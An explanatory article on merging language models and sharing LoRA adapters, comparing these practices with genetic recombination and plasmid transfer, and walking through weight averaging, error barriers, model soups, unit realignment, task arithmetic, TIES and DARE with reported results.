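# Model merging and shared adapters as recombination among AI lineages

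## Model lineages and the biology of mixing genes

Model merging makes a new AI model by combining the learned numbers of existing ones, usually through some form of averaging and with little or no further training. A related practice leaves the existing model unchanged and attaches a small file of extra numbers that someone else has trained. Both are common on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, where developers download each other's work, alter it and post the result. Because the new models start from older ones, researchers now describe them with terms from heredity, such as parents, siblings, families and sex. It matters which parts of this comparison hold, because where it does, a century of population genetics may help predict how abilities and faults spread among AI systems.

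### How one model descends from another

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using learned numbers called weights. The language model Mistral-7B has about seven billion of them. Developers first train the weights on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Fine-tuning trains a copy of the base model further on a narrower set of data, such as worked mathematics problems. The copy keeps the layout of the original, so two fine-tunes of the same base line up weight for weight. The simplest way to merge these two parents is to replace each pair of matching weights with a number between them, θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, where θ_A and θ_B are the parents' weights and λ, between 0 and 1, sets parent A's share.

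Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights frozen and trains only a small set of added weights, which can be stored in a separate file. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares the base model to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes.

A lineage is a line of models in which each starts from the weights of an earlier one, and a model family is everything that descends from one base. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, bred a family small enough to take in at a glance. Mistral-7B is the base. MetaMath and OpenChat are two of its fine-tunes, the former for mathematics and the latter for conversation. Their merge carries the label model-1-3, and a further cross between that child and OpenChat produced model-2-1. (The gains that Hu and colleagues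 report over the parents' mean score fit these pairings.)

| Model | Parents | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Winogrande (common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Mistral-7B | 44.89 | 75.77 | 70.51 | 63.72 |
| OpenChat | Mistral-7B | 52.15 | 80.74 | 65.96 | 66.28 |
| model-1-3 | MetaMath, OpenChat | 48.96 | 78.69 | 72.86 | 66.84 |
| model-2-1 | model-1-3, OpenChat | 50.94 | 80.11 | 75.13 | 68.72 |

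On two of the tests, each merge scores between its parents, and on mathematics each merge beats both. The scores come without margins of error, so the small differences deserve little weight, but the pattern already counts against the expectation that averaged weights give averaged abilities. Hu and colleagues also merged each of the two fine-tunes with a third, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but both of those merges had a lower average score than their better parent.

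### Clones, crosses and plasmids

An organism that reproduces asexually passes a copy of its whole genome to its offspring, and the copies differ from the original only by mutation. Sexual reproduction adds recombination, so the offspring carry genetic material from both parents in combinations that neither parent had.

Genes can also move between organisms that are not parent and child, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. Bacteria can take up loose DNA from their surroundings, a process *Antimicrobial resistance within the one health lens* calls transformation. Viruses can also carry DNA from one bacterium to another. In conjugation, a donor passes DNA to a recipient through direct contact. The DNA is often a plasmid, a small molecule that replicates separately from the bacterium's chromosome. According to *Conjugation dynamics depend on both the plasmid acquisition cost and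 the fitness cost*, roughly half of all plasmids can transfer themselves this way, some into a broad range of hosts, and plasmids are mainly responsible for the worldwide spread of antibiotic resistance.

A bacterium that receives a plasmid keeps its own genome and gains a few genes, whereas a sexual cross reshuffles whole genomes. But the distinction is blurry. Virolle, Goldlust and colleagues (2020) note in *Plasmid Transfer by Conjugation in Gram-Negative Bacteria* that conjugation is also called bacterial sex, and some plasmids carry pieces of the donor's chromosome with them.

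### What mixing gains and what it can spoil

Before anyone understood genes, the obvious theory of heredity was blending, in which offspring are an average of their parents. In the example from *Chip Off the Old Block*, a tall man and a short woman have a child of middling height. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this theory to argue against Darwin. If a single animal with a useful new trait mates with an ordinary one, the young have half of the trait, the grandchildren a quarter, and after five crosses about 3 per cent remains, which leaves natural selection almost nothing to work on.

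Mendel's particulate inheritance removed the difficulty, because a parent passes on a gene variant (an allele) whole or not at all. *Mendel and Darwin* recounts that in his copy of a book by Darwin, Mendel marked a passage about crosses whose offspring bore either pure white or pure yellow flowers, never a mixture. Darwin answered Jenkin differently. According to *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics*, he conceded that a one-off variation had a very poor chance, but held that many useful variations recur in many individuals. Dilution matters much less when both parents have the trait.

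When inheritance is particulate, recombination has an advantage that Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller each described. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different individuals. In a clonal population, the two lines compete, one dies out, and its mutation has to arise again in the surviving line. With recombination, one offspring can inherit both mutations. *The maintenance of sex* lists the conditions for this Fisher–Muller effect: mutations of small effect, large populations and high mutation rates.

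*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) tested the idea in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Half the lines carried a working F plasmid, which can insert itself into the chromosome and take chromosomal genes along when it moves to another cell. The controls carried the same plasmid with a gene for transfer removed. Cooper also varied the mutation rate about thirtyfold, so that useful mutations competed often in some lines and seldom in others. After 1,000 generations at the high mutation rate, the recombining lines had gained about 43 per cent in fitness and the controls 32 per cent. At the low rate, the gains were nearly equal, at 32 per cent for the recombining lines and 29 per cent for the controls.

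He then followed useful mutations in a single gene. They took an average of 300 generations to spread from first detection to the whole population with recombination, and 900 without. Only six lines had such a mutation, so the ratio is rough. In the two lines without recombination, he measured the carriers' advantage over their contemporaries falling from 3.4 and 4.6 per cent to slightly below zero as rival useful mutations spread among the non-carriers, which slowed the carriers' spread.

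Mixing can also do damage because genes do not act alone. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* defines epistasis as the dependence of a mutation's effect on its context, meaning the other variants present. A variant that helps in one genome may have no effect or do harm in another. Recombination creates new combinations of variants but also breaks up ones that work, so it may speed or slow adaptation, according to *Recombination and peak jumping*.

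Reproductive isolation is the extreme case. When two populations live apart, each accumulates genetic changes that are harmless within that population but harmful when combined with the other's changes. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* describes this Dobzhansky–Muller model as requiring negative epistasis between two genes, one from each species. The resulting hybrids fare badly or, like the mule, cannot reproduce.

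### The proposed correspondences

Hu and colleagues compared repeated merging with the selective breeding of wheat, and coined "model kinship" for the similarity between two models' weight changes from their common base. MetaMath and OpenChat have a kinship of 0.05, close to none, while the parents of the merged model model-2-1 have a kinship of 0.93. Hu and colleagues liken the stagnation they saw after many merges between such similar models to inbreeding.

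In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees of models on Hugging Face. They treated fine-tuning as asexual reproduction and suggested that merges amount to sexual reproduction "with two or more parents", but they left merges out of their genetic analysis.

Gilestro, a life scientist at Imperial College London, has taken the comparison furthest. He also grades the support for each entry in his dictionary of correspondences, from exact mathematics through measurement in trained networks to untested hypothesis.

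| In genetics | Among AI models | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual reproduction | Fine-tuning one parent, or training a child on one parent's output | Laufer and colleagues for fine-tuning; Gilestro for training on output |
| Sexual reproduction | Merging | All three works |
| Kinship and inbreeding | Similar weight changes; merges between near-identical models | Hu and colleagues |
| Allele | A capability or an answering convention | Gilestro |
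| Blending inheritance | Averaging, which dilutes what only one parent has | Gilestro |
| Fisher–Muller effect | A merge of specialists that beats every parent | Gilestro |
| Epistasis | Skills that depend on one another | Gilestro, as a hypothesis for language models |
| Reproductive isolation | Merges that fail because the parents learned contradictory answers | Gilestro |
| Gene on a plasmid | A shared adapter | None of the three |

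The three works define the gene differently. Laufer and colleagues use the metadata that developers post with a model, such as its licence and languages. This makes a huge repository easier to map, but a licence tag has no effect on what a model does, so similar tags among related models are evidence of developers' habits as much as of inheritance. Hu and colleagues use the weight changes themselves, which do determine behaviour, though no particular weight corresponds to a particular skill.

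Gilestro starts with an abstract "item", which may stand for a fact, a capability or a mode of behaviour, and ends with the answering convention, a way of answering a whole class of questions. One model has learned to answer two-way questions with "yes" or "no", another with "1" or "2". The two conventions are like rival alleles at one position on a chromosome, since a model can use only one of them to answer a given question. A skill with no rival takes up a new position and displaces nothing. The convention is the most useful of the three choices for following traits through a family, because anyone can test for it by asking the model questions. However, it is an observed behaviour, and its location in the weights is not yet known.

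The idea of blending needs the same care. In Gilestro's mathematical model, each parent has probability *q* of holding a rare item, and a parent that holds it produces it with frequency *p*. A child trained on the average of its parents' outputs has the item at an expected frequency of *q* × *p*, however many parents there are. Averaging over *N* parents makes a rare item *N* times more likely to be in the mixture, but divides its frequency by *N* when it is there. This is an exact form of Jenkin's dilution, but it applies to averaged outputs. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so the result holds for averaged weights only by analogy. The mathematics scores of the Mistral family show how much the effects of averaging weights can differ from those of averaging outputs.

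The comparison of adapters with plasmids is based only on their function. Laufer and colleagues count adapters among the forms of reproduction, and Gilestro's dictionary has no entry for horizontal transfer. In his experiments, the adapter is what a child inherits. But when a developer attaches a stranger's adapter to their own model, the adapter looks like a plasmid, because it is small and separable and changes the host's behaviour without altering the host's own weights. A plasmid with a broad host range can enter many species, whereas an adapter is trained on one base model, so the comparison holds only to the extent that the adapter also works on others.

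### Where models differ from organisms

Biologists rejected Lamarck's proposal that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, such as a blacksmith's muscles, because what an organism learns or develops in its lifetime does not enter the genes it passes on. In a model, however, learning changes the same weights that a descendant copies, so the descendant starts with whatever its parent learned.

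New variation is therefore far from random, since developers train models towards particular goals. Laufer and colleagues found that, in Hugging Face metadata, sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. If each child departed from its parent at random, the reverse would be true, so the finding suggests that fine-tunes of one parent tend to change in the same direction. Darwin's reply to Jenkin may then apply better to models than it did to animals, because a trait that many developers independently train into their models will often be present in both parents of a merge.

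Parentage is also less restricted than in biology. A merge can have three parents or thirty, in any proportions its maker chooses. A parent model does not age or die, so it can be merged with its own grandchild, and model-2-1 is already a merge of a child and its parent.

People also choose which models to merge and discard the failures, which is artificial selection. Gilestro points out that breeders of an engineered population can produce many candidate offspring and keep only the one that scores highest on a test. With a good test, they can avoid much of the damage that epistasis does to blind crosses. But selection acts on what the test measures. The family that Hu and colleagues bred had to do well on three benchmarks, so a trait they didn't measure, such as a readiness to refuse dangerous requests, could have weakened or disappeared without causing any merge to be discarded.

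### Two meanings of faster spread

The claim that merging and adapter sharing speed the spread of traits is about both how quickly a trait appears in more models and how quickly traits from different lineages combine in one model.

A trait can spread to many models without recombination. If a popular base model has a trait, every fine-tune of it may inherit that trait, and an adapter can carry a trait into as many models as people attach it to. A merge adds only one more model with the trait, unless many other models are then built from it.

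The Fisher–Muller effect applies to assembly, the combining of traits that arose in separate lineages. A merge of MetaMath and OpenChat can combine their skills, which no amount of copying will do. But a developer can also fine-tune OpenChat on mathematics data. A clone of bacteria has no such alternative and must wait for the second mutation to arise by chance, so recombination saves it a great deal of time. Compared with this extra training, a merge may save the developer a lot or very little, depending on what the training costs and whether the data are available.

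In Cooper's bacteria the two kinds of speed were linked. A useful mutation reached the whole population sooner because it could combine with other useful mutations instead of competing with them for limited room. A model repository, however, has no fixed size, and an outdated model stays available beside its successor. Models do compete for users and for use as parents, which may, but need not, restore some of the link.

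Generations are also an inconsistent unit of time for models. A bacterial generation is one cell division, but a model generation may be a merge that takes minutes or a training run that takes weeks. A process that takes few generations may therefore take longer than one that takes many. Averaging can also weaken a trait while passing it on, so the number of carriers depends on how strong the trait must be for a model to count as one.

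## Averaging the weights of related models

With N parents instead of two, the weighted average is θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where the shares λ₁ to λ_N are zero or more and add up to 1. In an equal merge, every share is 1/N. The merged model has as many weights as a single parent and takes no more compute to run.

It is surprising that averaging weights ever works, because the resulting model does not generally produce the average of its parents' outputs. Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so weights in different layers multiply one another. For example, a network with only two weights might multiply its input by the first and then by the second. A parent with weights 1 and 3 triples its input, and so does a parent with weights 3 and 1. Their average has weights 2 and 2, so it quadruples the input.

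The mismatch shrinks quickly as the parents' weights get closer. Parents with weights (1, 3) and (1.1, 3.1) multiply their input by 3 and 3.41, with a mean of 3.205, while the merged model multiplies it by 3.2025. In this network, the mismatch is a quarter of the product of the two weight differences, so halving both differences divides the mismatch by four.

A similar rule holds for large networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, state it for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

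loss of the equal merge − mean loss of the two parents ≤ (C/8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the parents' weights and C is the greatest curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly from the base, so d is small for two fine-tunes of the same base. The bound is only an upper limit, so distant parents may merge badly but won't necessarily do so.

### The error barrier

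To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers test a series of mixtures on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, summarise the result as the height of the error barrier:

barrier = max over λ of E(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − ½[E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

E is the share of test questions that a model gets wrong, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero, which Frankle and colleagues take to mean below two percentage points. Error is usually pictured as height in a landscape, where connected models lie in the same basin and unconnected ones are separated by a ridge.

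This formula suits parents that are about equally good. If one parent has 10 per cent errors and the other 30, and the error rises steadily from one to the other, the formula gives a barrier of 10 points even though no mixture has more errors than the worse parent. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing each mixture's loss with an average of the parents' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture, so that a steady rise gives a barrier of zero. Even then, a merge with no barrier can be much worse than its better parent, because it is compared with the parents' average.

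Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share for the barrier between them to disappear. They made two copies of an untrained image classifier and trained both on the same data in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, models between the two trained copies did no better than random guessing. They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 1.5 or 3 per cent of training, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the two networks they tested needed to share 16 and 20 per cent.

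Frankle and colleagues checked whether the result arose because a late split leaves the copies less time to drift apart. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were almost identical to the earlier ones, so the result came from the shared training before the split.

Fine-tunes of one base model share far more than that, because they split only after pretraining. As expected, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) generally found no barrier between two fine-tunes of the same pretrained image model, whether on photographs, drawings or chest X-rays. Song and Zheng explain that pretraining gives each unit in a network a role, which fine-tuning mostly preserves, so a weight in one fine-tune does much the same job as its counterpart in another. Similarly, chromosomes that exchange matching stretches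 carry the same genes in the same order.

However, sharing a base does not guarantee that two models can be averaged well. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from one base on language tasks such as recognising paraphrases can settle in a few separate basins. Models in the same basin tended to generalise in similar ways to unfamiliar data. So two sibling models may have similar test scores and still be separated by a barrier of higher loss, because they have learned to solve the task differently.

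### Model soups

Engineers had long averaged successive snapshots of a single training run. The practice of averaging separate fine-tunes owes most to *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the version that scores best on held-out data, but Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions.

Their main experiment used CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures paired with text. They fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, varying settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and training length. A uniform soup is the equal average of all 72 models. For a greedy soup, they ranked the models by accuracy on held-out images, started with the best and went down the list, adding each model to the average only if it did not lower the average's accuracy on those images. The final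 greedy soup contained five models.

They compared the soups with ensembles, which run several models on each image and average the outputs. The second column of scores is an average over five variants of the test, including sketches and unusual photographs.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
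| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup gained 0.65 points on the standard test and almost three on the variants, with no further training. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on the standard test because some of the models in it were bad. Fine-tunes made with a high learning rate can lie across a barrier from the others, and a uniform soup includes them all. Much of the greedy recipe's success therefore comes from choosing which models to include.

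Wortsman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 58 fine-tunes of a larger image model, ViT-G. A greedy soup of 14 models reached 90.94 per cent on ImageNet. The single model that did best on the held-out data reached 90.72, and the previous record was 90.88. The gains on text were smaller. With 32 fine-tunes per dataset, the procedure improved the language model T5 on all four language datasets tested, but improved the older BERT on only two.

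Why should a soup do nearly as well as an ensemble, which is much more expensive to run? For two parents, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation:

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½λ(1 − λ) × (V − K)

K is the curvature of the loss along the line between the parents. It is positive when the line crosses the bottom of a basin, and a positive K favours the soup. V measures how much the parents' scores differ on the answers to which the soup assigns substantial probability. A larger V favours the ensemble, and V is small when the parents are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except for models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the base.

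Averaging has since become routine. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that companies often use soups to produce their best-performing models. Developers also average a fine-tuned model with its base to recover general skills, such as following instructions, that the fine-tuning has damaged. Others average snapshots during pretraining, sometimes instead of gradually lowering the learning rate. In all these uses, the parent models have a common history.

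### Networks that compute the same thing in a different order

Two networks trained from separate random starts usually cannot be averaged, even if they behave identically. The smallest example is a network with two hidden units, which sit between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight a. The network adds the two units' results.

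| Network | w₁ | a₁ | w₂ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks return their input unchanged, but averaging their weights produces a network that returns zero for every input.

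Units of this type can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight by three and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the output unchanged. The parents (1, 3) and (3, 1) differ in this way, and averaging them gave an output that was wrong by a third.

Training doesn't favour any particular ordering of the units in a layer, so two separate runs will almost never produce the same one. A layer of n units has n! possible orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at about 10^55,109, and the network computes the same function under all of them.

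Their remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. The fastest of their three methods compares only the weights and searches for the order that maximises the sum of the products of corresponding weights. For networks A and B, this sum is −4 as they stand and 4 once B's units are swapped, so the method swaps them, and the average is then identical to A.

In a deep network, reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, and finding the best combination of orders for all layers is computationally intractable. Ainsworth and colleagues instead hold every layer but one fixed and find the best order for that one, which is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs. They then move to another layer and repeat until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. A second method matches units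 that respond to the same inputs, and a third trains the ordering to reduce the merged model's loss. The third gave the best results but needed by far the most computation.

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, reordering left a barrier between ResNets of ordinary width but none between much wider versions. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67 per cent, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would remove the rest. They also constructed a pair of artificial solutions that no reordering can connect, so the method's success depends on the kind of solution that ordinary training finds.

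They also merged networks trained on different data. One was trained mostly on the first fifty classes of an image collection and the other mostly on the last fifty. After alignment, the merged network had a lower loss on the full collection than either parent, although its accuracy was no better than theirs. An ensemble of the two parents and a single network trained on all the data both did better than the merged network.

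Aligning more than two models is harder. The original procedure reorders each model to match the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of unaligned models performs poorly, which makes it a poor target. The paper proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one model remains. Crisostomi's method aligns all the models to a common reference space at once and raises accuracy by up to 20 per cent when merging five models.

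Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can differ in ways that reordering cannot undo. Their layers communicate through a shared list of numbers, and one can rotate the whole list, like the axes of a map, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. Theus and colleagues included such rotations in the alignment and obtained low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between small GPT-2-type language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both parents instead of only one. They report barriers near zero for language models with 160 million weights and small barriers for models with more than a billion.

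Separate pretraining is therefore a weaker obstacle than it seemed a few years ago, but merging still has limits. Li and Shen fit the alignment by training it to lower the loss of the mixtures, which takes data and far more computation than an ordinary average. A low barrier on general text means that the merge predicts text about as well as its parents, but it does not show that the merge combines their special skills. Crisostomi still lists merging models with different architectures, or different ways of dividing text into units, as a problem for future work. Alignment also cannot reconcile parents that have learned contradictory answers, a cause of failure discussed in a later section.

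### Dilution

Within a family, the arithmetic of averaging resembles blending inheritance closely. Write each parent as the base plus a change, θᵢ = θ₀ + Δᵢ. The equal merge is then

θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)/N

Averaging N models that share a base preserves the base weights in full, but a change that only one parent has shrinks to 1/N of its size, as Gilestro notes. If the merged model is then averaged equally with one model after another that lacks the change, each merge halves what remains. Starting from the original carrier, t such merges leave 2^−t of the change, or about 3 per cent after five, which is Jenkin's figure.

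Behaviour need not fade at the same rate. Suppose that a base model prefers the answer "no" to some question by 1 point, and that fine-tuning adds 5 points to "yes", so the fine-tuned model prefers "yes" by 4. If the scores move in proportion to the weights, which is roughly true of small changes, each merge halves the added points, leaving 2.5 after the first, 1.25 after the second and 0.625 after the third. The model still answers "yes" after two merges but switches to "no" after the third, when the added points no longer outweigh the base model's preference. Anyone who tested only the answers would see no change until the third merge. This also matters for planted behaviours, which a later section covers.

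In Gilestro's result on rare items, *q* is the chance that a parent holds the item and *p* is how often a holder produces it. The result concerns averaged outputs, and it also covers the item's survival. Suppose a child learns from a sample of *n* outputs, drawn either from one randomly chosen parent or from the average of all N parents. If *np* is much smaller than 1, the item is about equally likely to appear at least once in either sample.

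As an example, suppose *q* = 0.2, *p* = 0.001, *n* = 50 and N = 4. With one random parent, the item survives if that parent holds it and at least one of the 50 outputs contains it. The probability of this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), or 0.98 per cent. With four parents, the chance that at least one holds the item rises from 20 to 59 per cent, but if only one does, the item's frequency in the average is 0.00025. Adding up the cases of one to four holders gives a survival probability of 0.99 per cent, almost the same as with one parent.

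This is only an analogy for averaged weights, because shrinking a change to 1/N of its size need not make the behaviour N times rarer. As the "yes" and "no" example shows, the behaviour may stay almost as common or disappear. Gilestro's remedy for dilution is to keep each item at the strength it has in its strongest holder. In practice, this means sending each question to the right specialist. The next section compares that approach with merges that resolve conflicts between the parents' changes.

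### Why common traits do better

For items that a parent produces often, averaging is safer than relying on one parent. If *p* in the example rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, a single parent that holds the item contributes about five copies to the sample, when one would be enough. The item's chance of survival is then 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent chance of picking a parent that holds it. Averaging four parents reduces the number of copies each holder contributes, but a lone holder still contributes more than one on average. Because at least one of the four is more likely to hold the item, its chance of survival rises to 46 per cent.

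Traits that all the parents share are safer still, which helps to explain why soups succeed, since every ingredient has learned the same task. If two parents make the same change to the weights, their average keeps it in full. A shared trait can also survive when the parents' changes differ. Wortsman and colleagues found that merging two fine-tunes tended to help more when their weight changes were closer to perpendicular, meaning that the changes had little in common weight for weight. An equal merge halves each change, but if the changes are small, each half still moves the output about half as far towards the right answer as its parent's full change did. Together, the two halves move it about as far as one full change. If only one parent makes a mistake, the merge moves the output only about half as far towards that mistake, because the other parent's change doesn't contribute to it.

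## Adding and subtracting task vectors

An equal merge of eight fine-tunes keeps only an eighth of any change that a single parent made. The obvious remedy is to add that change at more than an eighth of its size. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave developers a simple way to do so. They subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights and call the difference a task vector, which is the change Δ of the previous section under another name:

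τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

A merged model is then the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Nτ_N

Setting every coefficient λ to 1/N gives the equal average. But the coefficients don't have to add up to 1, and a negative coefficient subtracts a task vector.

### Addition

Adding every task vector at full size can overshoot. Two parents that learned the same thing would contribute it twice, and a large combined change can carry the model far from the base, where the effects of separate changes no longer simply add up. Ilharco and colleagues therefore scaled the whole sum by a single coefficient, which they chose by testing on held-out data. They recommended a value of 0.4, which for eight tasks is more than three times the 0.125 used in an equal average.

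The main test in "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used eight fine-tunes of CLIP, each specialised in one task, such as recognising car models, traffic signs or satellite images. Models made by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of each specialist's accuracy on its own task. The best model made by adding all eight kept an average of 91.2 per cent.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried task vectors from models that other people had trained. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on four text tasks, found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, and tested the effect of adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models. The best additions, chosen on held-out data, raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. This gain is small for a search over 427 candidates, but it required no further training.

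Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, so adding one hardly moves the model along the direction of another. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that addition works because near-perpendicular vectors interfere little with each other.

Crisostomi's explanation is based on how training works. Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If fine-tuning took only one step, the sum of several task vectors would exactly equal the step from training on all the tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and after the first one the specialists are at different points and follow different gradients, so the match is only approximate. Two observations by Ilharco and colleagues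 fit this account. Task vectors from the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning merged about as well as finished ones, and high learning rates hurt the merged models more than they hurt the specialists.

However, the effects of the changes are not simply proportional to their size. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations, whose output changes in proportion to changes in the weights. Merges of these approximations were less accurate than ordinary merges, so task arithmetic must also depend on the non-linear part of the network. But the approximations kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy when merged, which suggests that non-linearity also causes some of the interference.

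### Subtraction and analogies

Subtracting a task vector should make a model worse at that task without changing its performance on other tasks. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on their largest CLIP model, using ImageNet as the control task.

| Edit to the model | Average accuracy on the eight target tasks (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
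| Add a random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but it barely affected accuracy on the target tasks. So any change of that size would lower ImageNet accuracy by about the same amount, while the loss on the target tasks depends on the vector's direction. Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to reduce toxic text, which a later section covers.

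Recombination has no equivalent of this operation. A child may fail to inherit a parent's gene, but it cannot inherit the gene's opposite.

Developers can also combine addition and subtraction to build analogies. For example, a developer might want a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are favourable but have labelled reviews only from Amazon. Ilharco and colleagues took the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. This raised the smallest T5 model's accuracy on Yelp from 88.6 to 89.9 per cent, about halfway to the 91.1 per cent achieved by training on labelled Yelp reviews. The largest model started at 95.0 per cent and gained only 0.1 percentage points.

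### TIES

Choosing a larger coefficient strengthens every change equally, including changes that cancel each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, instead decide weight by weight which changes to keep. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (by default, the top 20 per cent) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the parents. The sign of the total, positive or negative, wins.
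3. Merge. Average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros.

The result is then multiplied by a coefficient λ and added to the base. Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven tasks, individual models trimmed to the largest 20 per cent of their changes did about as well as the full versions. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the small changes as noise that builds up during fine-tuning.

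If three parents changed a weight by +0.6, −0.1 and 0, the plain mean is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. TIES elects the positive sign and averages only the changes that have it, so the merged change is 0.6 before scaling. Trimming the −0.1 makes no difference here because the sign election already excludes it. Trimming would matter if the small change were +0.1, which would otherwise be averaged with the +0.6.

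| Parents' changes | Plain mean | TIES without trimming | TIES with changes of 0.1 trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, −0.1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +0.6, +0.1, 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| +0.6, +0.4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.6, −0.5, −0.3 | −0.07 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the third row, TIES still averages the two changes with the same sign. In the last row, it discards the largest single change because that change doesn't have the elected sign.

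Yadav and colleagues merged seven specialists for each of two T5 language models and eight for each of two CLIP image models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the coefficients for task arithmetic and TIES tuned on held-out data.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
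| Equal average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES scored highest among the merges for all four models, but it beat task arithmetic by much less than it trailed the specialists. The coefficient can matter more than the method. With the coefficient fixed at 0.4, task arithmetic scored only 60.4 per cent on ViT-B/32, below the equal average. TIES with fixed settings scored 72.4 per cent on ViT-B/32, but on T5-base it scored 69.7 per cent, behind task arithmetic's 73.2.

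Much of the remaining loss seems to come from choosing the wrong signs. Yadav and colleagues used TIES to merge eleven specialists, each a small set of added weights, and the merged model scored 66.4 per cent. When they took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks, the score rose to 72.0, slightly above the specialists' 71.4. The result shows that a single set of weights could hold nearly everything the specialists had learned, but the method is impractical because it requires the joint training that merging is supposed to replace.

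### DARE

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, a change of +0.6 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 0.6.

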